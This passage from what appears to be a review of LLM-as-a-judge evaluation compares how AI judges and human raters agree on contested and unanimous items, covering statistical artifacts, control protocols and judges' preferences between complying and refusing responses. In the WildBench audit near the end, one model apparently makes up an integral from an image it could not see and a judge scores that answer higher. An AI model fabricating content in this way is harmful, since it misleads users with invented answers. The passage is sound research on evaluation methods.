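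The comparison with people is mostly the same as on MNLI. Every judge scores far below people on unanimous summaries. On contested summaries, every judge scores above people except Sonnet on coherence, which scores 0.17 against 0.19 for people.

But the judges' own scores show a different pattern. For coherence, Mistral's alpha is 0.35 when the experts agree and 0.55 when they all differ, so it seems to do better on the harder summaries. This is probably because people tend to agree most at the ends of a scale, and Mistral hardly ever gave a 5 and never gave a 1. The experts' median coherence score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries, so Mistral missed many of the scores on which people were surest.

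Spearman's correlation, which measures only whether the judge ranks summaries in the same order as people, supports this explanation. By that measure, Mistral did slightly better on the unanimous summaries, at 0.62 against 0.57. It tended to rank good summaries above bad ones but scored the best ones too low, which a better prompt or a simple rescaling might partly fix.

Contested items are also a poor basis for choosing between judges. On the contested relevance ratings, Mistral had a higher rank correlation with the experts' median than Sonnet did, 0.42 to 0.36. When one expert's ratings replaced the median, both correlations fell sharply and Sonnet's was higher, 0.22 to 0.19.

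The chatbot comparisons provide much less data. The researchers used only MT-Bench comparisons with at least three human votes, from three pairings of models. Here, a comparison is "split" if between 60% and 80% of voters chose the majority verdict.

| Models compared | All items | Unanimous items | GPT-4 matches | Split items | GPT-4 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5 | 52 | 26 | 85% | 18 | 67% |
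| Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 | 36 | 14 | 57% | 21 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 38 | 11 | 91% | 20 | 55% |

In the second row, GPT-4 agrees with people more often when they are split than when they are unanimous. But with only 14 unanimous items, one different verdict would move that score by seven points. Across all three pairings, GPT-4 matches the majority on 40 of 51 unanimous items (78%) and 39 of 59 split ones (66%). Sonnet matches it on 73% and 56%. Both judges do better on unanimous items, as expected, but samples this small could produce these differences by chance. MT-Bench has too few repeated votes to show whether the MNLI pattern holds for chatbot answers.

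### Why even a coin can beat two people

A judge needs no skill to lead on contested items. Suppose two people answer a yes/no question about every item and disagree on a share *s* of the items. They agree on the remaining 1 − *s*.

Suppose we also answer every question by flipping a coin. When the two people agree, the coin matches both of them half the time. When they split, it always matches exactly one of them. Its average agreement with a person is therefore 50% whatever the value of *s*. If the people split on more than half the items, the coin agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

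A decent judge overtakes them much sooner. If it is right on 90% of the items on which people agree and guesses on the rest, its agreement with a person is

0.9 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × *s* = 0.9 − 0.4*s*

This exceeds 1 − *s* as soon as *s* is more than one in six.

| Items on which the two people split | People with each other | 90% judge with a person | Coin with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
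| 10% | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| 16.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 66% | 50% |

The judge's score falls with each row of the table, but the human score falls faster. A judge that is right on 95% of the agreed items passes the human score when about 9% of items are split, and one that is right on 80% passes it at about 29%. Whether the judge guesses on split items makes no difference, because with two people and two possible answers, any answer matches one person and misses the other.

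Real data fall within this range. The MT-Bench experts split on 19% of comparisons without ties, which is more than one in six. A judge that matched them on 93% of the other comparisons would agree with a person 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did. This arithmetic alone could explain why GPT-4 agreed with the experts four points more often than they agreed with each other.

Elangovan and colleagues showed the same effect by simulating two raters and a third labeller that answered at random, then varying the share of items on which the two raters agreed. Their code for the yes/no version creates 200 split items and 100 agreed ones. With that mix, the two raters have an alpha of about −0.33, while a random labeller's alpha should be close to 0, so the random labeller looks better. As the share of agreed items rises, the raters' alpha climbs well above the random labeller's. They found the same with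 three ordered labels.

The problem can also affect formal tests of whether a model may replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test that allows the model a wider margin as people disagree more. A random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. The paper recommends using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, turns this into a simple model of expert performance. If three in five experts choose the majority answer, another expert with the same training should match it about 60% of the time. A coin flip would match it 50% of the time, so the expert beats chance by only ten percentage points, compared with fifty when all experts agree. On 100 items split this way, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting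 at least 80 right. With a 90% chance per item, the expert would almost certainly do so.

They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists provided the labels, and three others took the same test as the models. These three matched the majority label on about 95% of the findings where all five agreed, and on 63% of those where the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

For "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists' F1 score (which balances missed findings against false alarms) fell from 0.98 on the agreed images to 0.72 on the split ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points below the radiologists on the agreed images. The four models tested averaged 0.76 on the split images, about four points above the radiologists, mainly because the radiologists' score fell while the models' scores hardly changed. Across all findings, the average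 gap between models and radiologists on split images was close to zero. Sorting by agreement has a very similar effect when models judge text, although reading X-rays is a different task.

### Fourteen political-science tasks and thirteen models

The largest recent test on text is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean), cited earlier for the effect of majority voting on agreement. It used 100 texts drawn at random from each of 14 published political-science studies. Each task was a yes/no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a UN speech treats climate change as a security threat.

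The authors, all PhD students, coded the texts themselves without discussing them. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the same written instructions. The models labelled texts rather than grading other models' outputs, but judging also consists mostly of applying a written rule to a text.

Human agreement ranged across tasks from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotive language in parliament. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Most models got worse on the second group, but all twelve had higher alphas with the coders than the coders had with each other. This is the same crossover as in MNLI, but between whole tasks.

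To sort individual texts, the researchers set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. They then compared each model with the third coder, and repeated this with each coder set aside in turn. The human column below is calculated from the published counts of unanimous and split texts, so it may differ by a point or two from an average taken study by study.

| Tasks and texts | Models match the third coder | The other two coders match the third |
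|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement, other two agree | 89% | about 93% |
| Higher agreement, other two split | 66% | 50% |
| Lower agreement, other two agree | 81% | about 84% |
| Lower agreement, other two split | 65% | 50% |

The models' agreement falls by 23 points in the first group of tasks and 16 in the second. Human agreement is necessarily 50% when two people split on a yes/no question, because exactly one of them matches the third. The models again trail humans slightly on items where people agree, but score well above that fixed 50% where people split, at 65% or 66%. They may have picked up something about how a third reader would vote, though a model could also beat 50% just by favouring whichever answer is more common among these texts.

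The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided people. The study measures this with Gini impurity, which is roughly the chance that two models picked at random give different answers. In the higher-agreement tasks, it was 0.075 when the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they split. In the lower-agreement tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. Two dissenters among thirteen models would give a value of 0.26, so most of the models usually agreed even on split texts.

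*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found a similar link with only two judges. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed.

A developer looking for contested items should probably compare different models rather than rerun one. When the political-science team ran seven open models ten times on each text, three of them changed their answers significantly more often on texts that divided people. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the share of texts with at least one changed answer rose from 11% to 41%. The other four models showed no clear difference. These results fit with Sonnet's steadiness on MNLI.

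The three coders were not specialists in all 14 subjects, so their disagreements could have come from a lack of knowledge. To check, the team recruited five experts for two of the tasks and gave them the ten texts per task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. The three coders had the same agreement rates, to the nearest percentage point. The sample is small, but it suggests that expertise would not have settled the disagreements on most of the difficult texts.

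Crowd workers on the same two tasks agreed with each other only 60% of the time on the easy texts and 66% on the hard ones. Sorting items by how much inattentive raters disagree may therefore pick out carelessly rated items instead of contested ones.

### Whether ambiguity is the shared cause

Nakamura, Tan and Yean conclude that ambiguity in the text or the coding rule leads both people and models to disagree on the same texts. A model that differs from a human coder is therefore not necessarily wrong, and they see no reason to give the human label automatic priority.

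Their best evidence is an experiment with one task, which asked whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. The three coders and all the models then labelled the same texts again. Alpha among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several newer models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them, so much of the original disagreement was evidently about what the question meant.

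The human improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the coders had rewritten the instructions themselves, and working on them together could have brought their views closer. That can't explain why models improved too. But Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the new instructions, perhaps because they had trouble following the longer, more complicated text.

One rewritten task out of fourteen is not enough to show that ambiguity explains most disagreements in the others. Difficult texts would also produce more disagreement among coders, among models and between the two. For example, people and models could both miss the one relevant sentence near the end of a long passage, even if everyone who noticed it would agree on the answer. Some splits are probably just mistakes, as in the amusement park example from SNLI.

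The conclusion also fits split texts better than unanimous ones. If all five people say that a sentence about two women contradicts one about men fighting, ambiguity is a poor explanation for a model's different answer. Elangovan and colleagues emphasize such cases, while Nakamura, Tan and Yean emphasize texts where no single label is clearly right. The two positions are compatible, and both give a reason to report a judge's agreement separately for each level of human agreement. On contested items, whether a judge matches the pooled label is only weak evidence of how good the judge is.

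## Whether the judge's lead on contested items is real

On the MNLI sentence pairs that people disagreed on most, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha was 0.33 higher than the human alpha. He and colleagues point out two faults in comparisons like this. First, the judge is compared with a pooled label, which is steadier than the single ratings people are compared with. Second, researchers select the contested items for disagreement in the same ratings they use to measure human agreement, so the human score on those items is bound to be low. The judge's ratings play no part in the selection, so it doesn't lower the judge's score in the same way.

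### How a newcomer with no extra skill comes out ahead

Suppose five people answer a yes/no question about each of many texts. Each person is right 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and no text is harder than any other. They will still split three to two on 26% of the texts by chance alone. A sixth person, who is equally accurate, then answers the same questions.

| Who is compared | All texts | Texts split three to two |
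|---|---|---|
| Two of the five with each other | 68% | 40% |
| One of the five with the majority of the other four | 74% | 30% |
| The newcomer with the majority of all five | 77% | 68% |
| The newcomer with one of the five | 68% | 54% |

(A coin flip settles ties among the other four.)

In the usual comparison, between the third row and the first, the newcomer leads by 9 points on all texts and by 28 points on the contested ones, despite being no better than anyone else.

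Comparing the third row with the second is fairer, because both involve a majority. On all texts, this reduces the false lead to 3 points, which remain because five votes make a slightly steadier majority than four. On contested texts, where people split three to two, it increases the lead to 38 points, because no person can agree with a majority of the other four. Removing one of the three people on the larger side leaves the others tied, and removing one of the two on the smaller side leaves a three-to-one majority against that person. Fixing the first fault can therefore make the second worse.

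### The protocol step by step

The protocol that He and colleagues propose starts by sorting items into strata according to how far the raters agree. Within each stratum, it then compares the judge with people in three ways, all using a version of Krippendorff's alpha for ranked scores:

raw lead = alpha(judge, median of all raters) − alpha(raters with each other)

matched lead = alpha(judge, median of all raters) − alpha(each rater, median of the other raters)

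pairwise lead = average alpha(judge, one rater) − average alpha(one rater, another rater)

The researchers subtract in the opposite order and call the result a gap, so their gap of −0.24 is a lead of 0.24 for the judge.

The raw lead is the usual comparison. For the matched lead, each person is held out in turn. With six raters and 400 messages, this gives 2,400 pairs of one person's score and the median of the other five, and a single alpha is computed over all the pairs. The raw lead equals the matched lead plus the difference between the two human alphas, so that difference shows how much of the raw lead comes from the unequal targets. The pairwise lead treats the judge as one more rater, which avoids pooling.

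None of the three removes the selection effect, because the same ratings still sort the items. The protocol has two controls for that.

The split-panel control divides six raters into two groups of three. The first group's ratings decide which items are contested. The second group supplies the human baseline: each member is compared with the median of the other two, while the judge is compared with the median of all three. The control averages the judge's lead over all 20 ways to choose the first group. If two raters in the first group disagree because one made a mistake, that mistake doesn't affect how well the second group agrees.

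The other control removes one rater from the panel and scores that person as if they were the model. The remaining raters' labels determine which items are contested, form the pooled label and provide the human baseline. Each rater takes a turn as the judge, so on average the held-out raters are no better than the raters they are compared with, and any lead they show must come from the method.

### Three software-engineering benchmarks

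He and colleagues applied the protocol to ratings and judge scores that earlier studies released. From each study, they used the judge that had agreed most with the human raters.

| Items | Number | Raters per item | What they rated | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java and Python code | 1,163 | 3, from a pool of 9 | content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages written by developers | 400 | 6 | "What" (does it describe the change?) and "Why" (does it explain the reason?) | GPT-4 |
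| Java code snippets | 124 | 9 | readability | Mistral Large |

There are nine sets of ratings, counting the two programming languages separately. Across all items, the judge scored 0.03 to 0.30 below the held-out rater in every set. People also did better than the judge in the pairwise comparison in all nine sets, although the difference on readability could be due to chance.

The readability ratings show how much the first fault can matter even without any sorting. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, which was 0.12 lower than a held-out rater's alpha of 0.40 with the median of the other eight raters. With only 124 snippets, this deficit was not statistically significant. The judge appears to lead by 0.05 if its alpha is instead compared with the nine raters' alpha with each other, which was 0.23.

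### Contested commit messages

Half of the commit messages were contested on "Why". GPT-4's lead on these 200 messages depends heavily on the comparison.

| Comparison | GPT-4 | People | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Matched | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Pairwise | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07 (significant) |
| Split panel | | | 0.03 |

(The leads come from unrounded alphas.)

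The judge's raw lead shrinks by three quarters when people are also scored against a pooled label. The earlier study that released these messages made the same unequal comparison. According to He and colleagues, it found that GPT-4's correlation with the six raters' mean rating was close to the correlations between pairs of raters, and concluded that GPT-4 performed about as well as a person.

The pairwise lead is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than a person here. The six raters' disagreements still determine which messages count as contested, and in the made-up case above, that alone gave the newcomer a 14-point pairwise lead.

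The researchers also ran a stricter check. They held out one rater, let the other five sort the messages and form the median, and scored both GPT-4 and the held-out rater against that median. Neither had any influence on the sorting. GPT-4 scored 0.04 below the held-out rater, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 below to 0.03 above. This is stronger evidence against a real lead than a non-significant matched lead, which could just mean that the sample was too small, because the interval leaves room for only a very small lead.

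On "What", GPT-4 had no lead on the contested messages. Its alpha was 0.15, below both the raters' agreement with each other (0.24) and the held-out rater's score (0.34).

### Contested code summaries

The code summaries have only three raters each, so holding one out leaves a median of two scores. Suppose the three people give a summary 1, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 matches the median exactly. When we hold the raters out in turn, the person who gave 1 is compared with a median of 4, and the person who gave 5 with a median of 2. Only the person who gave 3 matches the median of the other two. He and colleagues say that the matched baseline needs at least four raters to smooth out noise effectively, and the split panel needs six. For these summaries they relied on the control that puts a person in the judge's place.

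| Content adequacy, contested summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with the median of three raters | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Held-out rater with the median of the other two | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4-turbo's matched lead | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A person's lead in the judge's place | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries as that person | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A person in the judge's place has a lead of about the same size as GPT-4-turbo's 0.43. So although GPT-4-turbo's lead is statistically significant in both languages, it is not strong evidence that the judge is better than people.

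The last two rows allow a closer comparison than the third and fourth because they use the same summaries and the same two raters. In this comparison, the person's lead is larger than GPT-4-turbo's by 0.22 in Java and 0.09 in Python. So the model seems to do somewhat worse than an ordinary rater on contested summaries.

The control also includes more contested summaries. The original contested group contains only 23 Java summaries and 68 Python ones, because all three scores must differ. The control counts a summary as contested whenever the two remaining raters disagree, which applies to about a third of the Java summaries and half of the Python ones. But many of these disagreements are milder, so the control covers a somewhat different kind of item.

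A judge can have a large lead over the held-out rater even when it agrees poorly with the pooled label. For conciseness ratings on the 18 contested Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Its matched lead was still 0.43, because the held-out rater's alpha was −0.53.

A similar control would help with the political-science texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. When two coders disagreed on a text, models matched the third coder about 65% of the time, while the two who disagreed necessarily averaged 50%. We would need a fourth coder to tell whether 65% is high. If, for example, everyone were right 80% of the time, a fourth coder would match the third on 68% of such texts.

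### The perfect human score on unanimous items

Judges do worse than people on the unanimous items, where the human alpha is always 1.00. GPT-4-turbo's alpha on unanimous code summaries ranged from 0.18 for the conciseness of Python summaries to 0.68 for their content adequacy. On unanimous commit messages, GPT-4's alpha was 0.87 for "What" and 0.58 for "Why".

This comparison is also unfair, but this time to the judge. The human score is 1.00 only because the researchers selected items on which these particular raters agreed. Another rater might well have disagreed with them on some of those items.

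The stricter check on the commit messages measures this effect. When the other five raters do the sorting, the held-out rater's alpha on unanimous messages drops from 1.00 to 0.93 for "What" and 0.76 for "Why". GPT-4 is still significantly below the held-out rater on both, so its shortfall is real but smaller than it first looked. On readability, Mistral Large's shortfall in the highest-agreement group falls from 0.27 to 0.13 and is no longer significant.

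The same caution applies to MNLI, where Sonnet scored 0.17 below the perfect human score on the unanimous items. That gap would probably be smaller if the human score measured how often a sixth person agreed with the other five.

The strata also depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose, so they repeated the analysis without cut-offs. They sorted the items from least to most disagreement and made the matched comparison in overlapping windows of 100 or 120 items. People were clearly ahead of the judge where the raters agreed most. Their lead shrank towards zero as disagreement grew, and on some criteria the judge moved ahead in the most contested windows.

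### Newer models and multi-agent judges

He and colleagues then gave the same items to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, using the prompts from the original studies. They also tested two multi-agent methods. In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate a final score. SE-Jury applies several judging strategies to the same model and combines their scores. They ran both methods on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, to limit costs.

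The table shows each judge's alpha with the pooled label across all items, along with the held-out rater's score.

| Ratings | Held-out rater | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
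| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit messages, "What" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages, "Why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
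| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

None of the three newer models matches the held-out rater on any of the nine rows, and no newer judge beats the original one on more than four. The multi-agent methods are ahead of the held-out rater on readability, and CodeVisionary's lead is significant in the stricter check, where the pooled label comes from the other eight raters. The researchers don't treat these leads as proof of better judgement, because they warn that the readability data only weakly separate good judges from random scoring.

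Newer models do worse than GPT-4 on "Why". One likely reason is that GPT-4's setup had scored best among several on these same messages, so its score partly reflects luck. The prompts were also written with older models in mind. The results are better evidence of how new models perform with an old judging prompt than of the best they can do.

On contested "Why" messages, the three newer models scored between 0.50 and 0.56, above the raters' agreement with each other (0.40) but below the held-out rater's 0.57.

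### Why alpha can fall below zero when every rater agrees

On the 85 commit messages whose "Why" scores were unanimous, alpha was 0.04 for GPT-5.5, −0.03 for Opus 4.8 and −0.33 for SE-Jury. These figures suggest that the judges did no better than guessing on the clearest messages. He and colleagues attribute the low alphas to skewed scores.

Suppose six raters all give 0 to each of ten messages because none of them explains the change. A judge gives 0 to five of the messages and 1 to the other five, so it is never more than one point off on a five-point scale. The observed disagreement is 0.5. The pooled scores are fifteen 0s and five 1s, so the expected disagreement is 2 × 15 × 5 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.39. Alpha is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.39, or about −0.27.

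Now suppose the raters unanimously give 0 to five messages and 4 to the other five. The judge again misses by one point on five of the ten messages, scoring two of the 0s as 1 and three of the 4s as 3. If we treat the scores as evenly spaced numbers, alpha is now 0.93. The judge's errors are as frequent and as small as before, but the messages now differ enough for alpha to reflect the judge's ability to tell good ones from bad ones.

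A low alpha on unanimous items can therefore come from a small, consistent difference in how strictly the judge uses the scale. This is still a flaw, and GPT-4 reached 0.58 on the same messages, but a developer might be able to correct it by describing each score more clearly. Human-Ceiling Agreement, a measure from the same paper, uses the distance between scores and sets the human level at 1. The three newer models reach 0.75 to 0.80 on this measure for "Why" across all messages. SE-Jury reaches 0.05, so skew can't explain most of its disagreement with the human raters.

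### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) also holds out each rater in turn, but does so to decide whether a model may replace a human annotator on a given task. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators whose label the model matches, and the same share for the held-out person. Whichever of the two has the higher share wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Over all items, this gives

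model's advantage = share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person

person's advantage = share of items on which the person does at least as well as the model

The model beats an annotator if its advantage is significantly greater than the annotator's advantage minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is than the annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

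In a test of six models on ten datasets, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval with plain prompts, while most passed on tasks such as identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o did at least as well as a person on 77% of items on average, but it beat none of the three annotators.

The test avoids both faults. It compares the model and the person against the same remaining labels, and it doesn't sort the items, so there is no selection effect. But without sorting, it gives no separate result for contested items, which can influence the verdict in a way that is easy to miss.

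Suppose a yes/no task has three annotators, and one of them is compared with the model by how often each matches the other two. When the other two disagree, any answer matches exactly one of them, so the model and the person tie. Only the items on which the other two agree can separate the model from the person. Suppose the person leads by 30 points on those items. If the model is allowed to trail by up to 20 points, it fails. But if 40% of the items in the dataset are contested, the overall gap shrinks to 18 points, and with enough items the same model passes.

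Calderon and colleagues expect disagreement to have the opposite effect, because inconsistent annotators add noise and make it harder for a model to achieve a statistically significant win. They usually found this in their simulations, but when annotators were unreliable and there were many possible labels, ties became common and the model passed more easily. They recommend reporting human agreement alongside the verdict and using a smaller allowance when annotators agree poorly.

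They also prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority label, or the mean for numerical scores. Such a judge ties with a held-out person who chose the majority label and beats one who chose another label, because removing that person takes a vote away from their label and none from the majority. For the evenly split video game prompt, the ideal score would be 0, which no rater gave.

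Skewed labels can drag alpha below zero, but they make this test easier to pass. In SummEval, the majority score for factual consistency was 5 on 89% of the summaries, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral 7B did at least as well as a person on 87% of the consistency ratings, compared with about 45% for the other models, because it gave 5 nearly as often as people did. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

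*AltRA-Test*, a follow-up from some of the same researchers, no longer requires the same people to label every item. It takes three human ratings per item, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks whether alpha among the three falls by more than a small margin. The model and each human rater contribute a single rating per item, so the first fault doesn't arise here either.

Its results suggest that people's overall lead in the software-engineering data may not hold in other fields. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 49 of those 71 the mixed panel agreed more closely than the all-human one. The outcome depended mostly on the dataset. All eleven models tested on restaurant reviews passed, while none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha among the human raters was 0.90. The test doesn't sort items by consensus,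 so it is unclear whether the gains came from contested items or from ones where a human rater made a mistake.

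## What judges decide when human raters split

When raters split two to two, there is no majority for a judge to match, so an agreement score can't be used to assess the judge, and its verdicts are more informative. Zhang and colleagues sorted the response pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by how much raters agreed, and also had an LLM judge compare the responses in each pair. They used the Arena-Hard prompt, from the makers of Chatbot Arena, which lets the judge call a tie. They don't name the model they used as the judge.

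| How the raters voted | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters diverged as when they agreed. The result for HelpSteer2 is less clear. The judge named a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs, which is between its rates for agreed ties and agreed preferences, and only the strongly split pairs reached the rate for agreed preferences. The groups also seem to come from just 500 held-out pairs per dataset. If so, the strongly split groups contain only about 55 and 75 pairs, and their percentages have a margin of error of about eleven points.

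The table supports the claim that judges are decisive on contested pairs, but not that they side with the majority or favour one kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues write that judges "promote the majority preference", but these percentages count how often a judge picked a winner, not how often it picked the majority's favourite. A judge that called ties on about 26% of the diverging pairs and flipped a coin on the rest would get the same 73.8%.

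### How often judges side with a narrow majority

The most direct evidence comes from the MNLI sentence pairs. Elangovan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet matched the majority label 61% of the time on the most split items, nearly all of which were three-to-two votes. Picking at random between the two labels people chose would have matched the majority about 50% of the time, so the model leaned slightly towards the majority.

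In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. People agreed with each other only 56% of the time, but the judge matched their majority on 72% of the pairs of arguments. On average, 65% of a pair's raters were in the majority, so the judge picked the majority's side somewhat more often than a randomly chosen rater would. In the subset with the closest votes, where the majority averaged 59%, the judge matched it 71% of the time.

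*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has unusually good human data on scores, with 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Four LLM judges rated the same responses. Their scores correlated less strongly with the average human score on the responses that divided people most, and also on responses of similar quality. Part of that drop may be arithmetical. A response that gets many 1s and many 5s averages near 3, so the most divisive responses tend to have similar averages. Correlations usually fall when the averages vary less, even if the judge's errors are no larger.

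Judges seem to side with narrow majorities more often than not, but far from always. The rate depends on the task, so a figure measured on sentence pairs may not hold for chatbot answers.

### Which kinds of answer win

Zhang and colleagues also examined which responses the judges preferred. They took diverging MultiPref pairs with prompts from a collection built to test harmlessness, and sorted the responses by how they handled the request. The first row below covers pairs in which one response complied and the other refused. In the remaining rows, both responses refused, but only one had the named feature.

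| Response that ... | Wins | Loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies, against a refusal | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| states plainly that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

Excluding ties, the complying response won 79% of the time. Among refusals, the judge preferred those that offered an alternative, and even those that criticised the user, to those that merely declined. Length may explain part of this, since refusals with advice or a lecture are usually longer than bare ones.

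These figures show that the judge clearly leaned one way, but not that it departed from human opinion. A pair counts as diverging even if three raters disagree with one. If three of the four raters typically wanted the model to comply, a judge that favoured compliance would side with the majority. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the human votes leaned on these pairs. They object that a developer could reasonably have chosen the opposite policy, and the judge would mark down that developer's model on most such pairs.

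In a separate test, they used underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, and responses from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o identified the responses that covered several readings of the request and those that asked the user to clarify. An LLM judge then scored each response individually. Responses covering several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those asking for clarification averaged 6.94.

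The test involved no human ratings, so it shows what the judge prefers but not whether people would have disagreed. The test also puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the judge sees only one turn and gives no credit for the better answer that might have followed the user's reply.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that judges lean in particular directions because they weigh the same qualities differently. The study had 21 LLM judges choose between responses in 50,013 pairs and separately compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. After two judges were excluded for severe position bias, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one pair about home workouts, eight judges preferred one response and eleven the other. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that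 gave a consistent answer found response A more insightful, but they differed over which quality mattered more.

The researchers estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. These estimates were stable for any one judge but varied between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, put more weight on empathy than on correctness. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 selected cases, agreeing on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of the overall choices.

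The 85.9% probably overstates agreement somewhat, because it includes only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders. Judges that chose different winners also agreed less about factual accuracy, picking the same response as more accurate only 64.2% of the time, so not every split between judges is a matter of priorities. When a split does come from priorities, replacing one judge with another can reverse the verdict on a contested pair even if both judges describe the two responses in the same way.

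### The WildBench audit

WildBench is a benchmark that ranks models by having an LLM judge grade their answers to prompts from real conversations. To find out how much of it was contested, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict how people's 1-to-5 ratings of a response would be distributed. They measured divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so a response with a 30% chance of each gets 0.09. They averaged this over five top-ranked models' answers to each prompt, then read the 50 most divisive prompts, about 5% of the benchmark.

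On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused. WildBench's judge preferred the complying response in all 21. Another eight prompts were underspecified. On six of these, one of the models asked for clarification, and the judge ruled against it in five of the six.

The most divisive prompt asked for details about a person in a photograph, including hair colour and height. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 Turbo both refused. Gemini explained the privacy problem and suggested other ways to find the information, and scored 7. GPT-4 Turbo said only that it couldn't help, and scored 3.

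Another prompt linked to a picture of an integral and asked for its value by three methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and wrote out an integral, and the judge gave it an 8. GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view images and asked the user to type the expression, and the judge gave it a 3. If Claude had only the link, it made up the integral. In that case, the choice between the two answers wasn't a matter of taste, and the judge gave the worse one the higher score.

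No panel of people rated these answers, so a model made only a rough prediction of which prompts were divisive. Given one strongly diverging pair and one agreed pair from HelpSteer2, the model would rank the diverging pair as more divisive about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the prompts by hand made up for some of this error, and a result of 21 out of 21 is hard to explain by chance.

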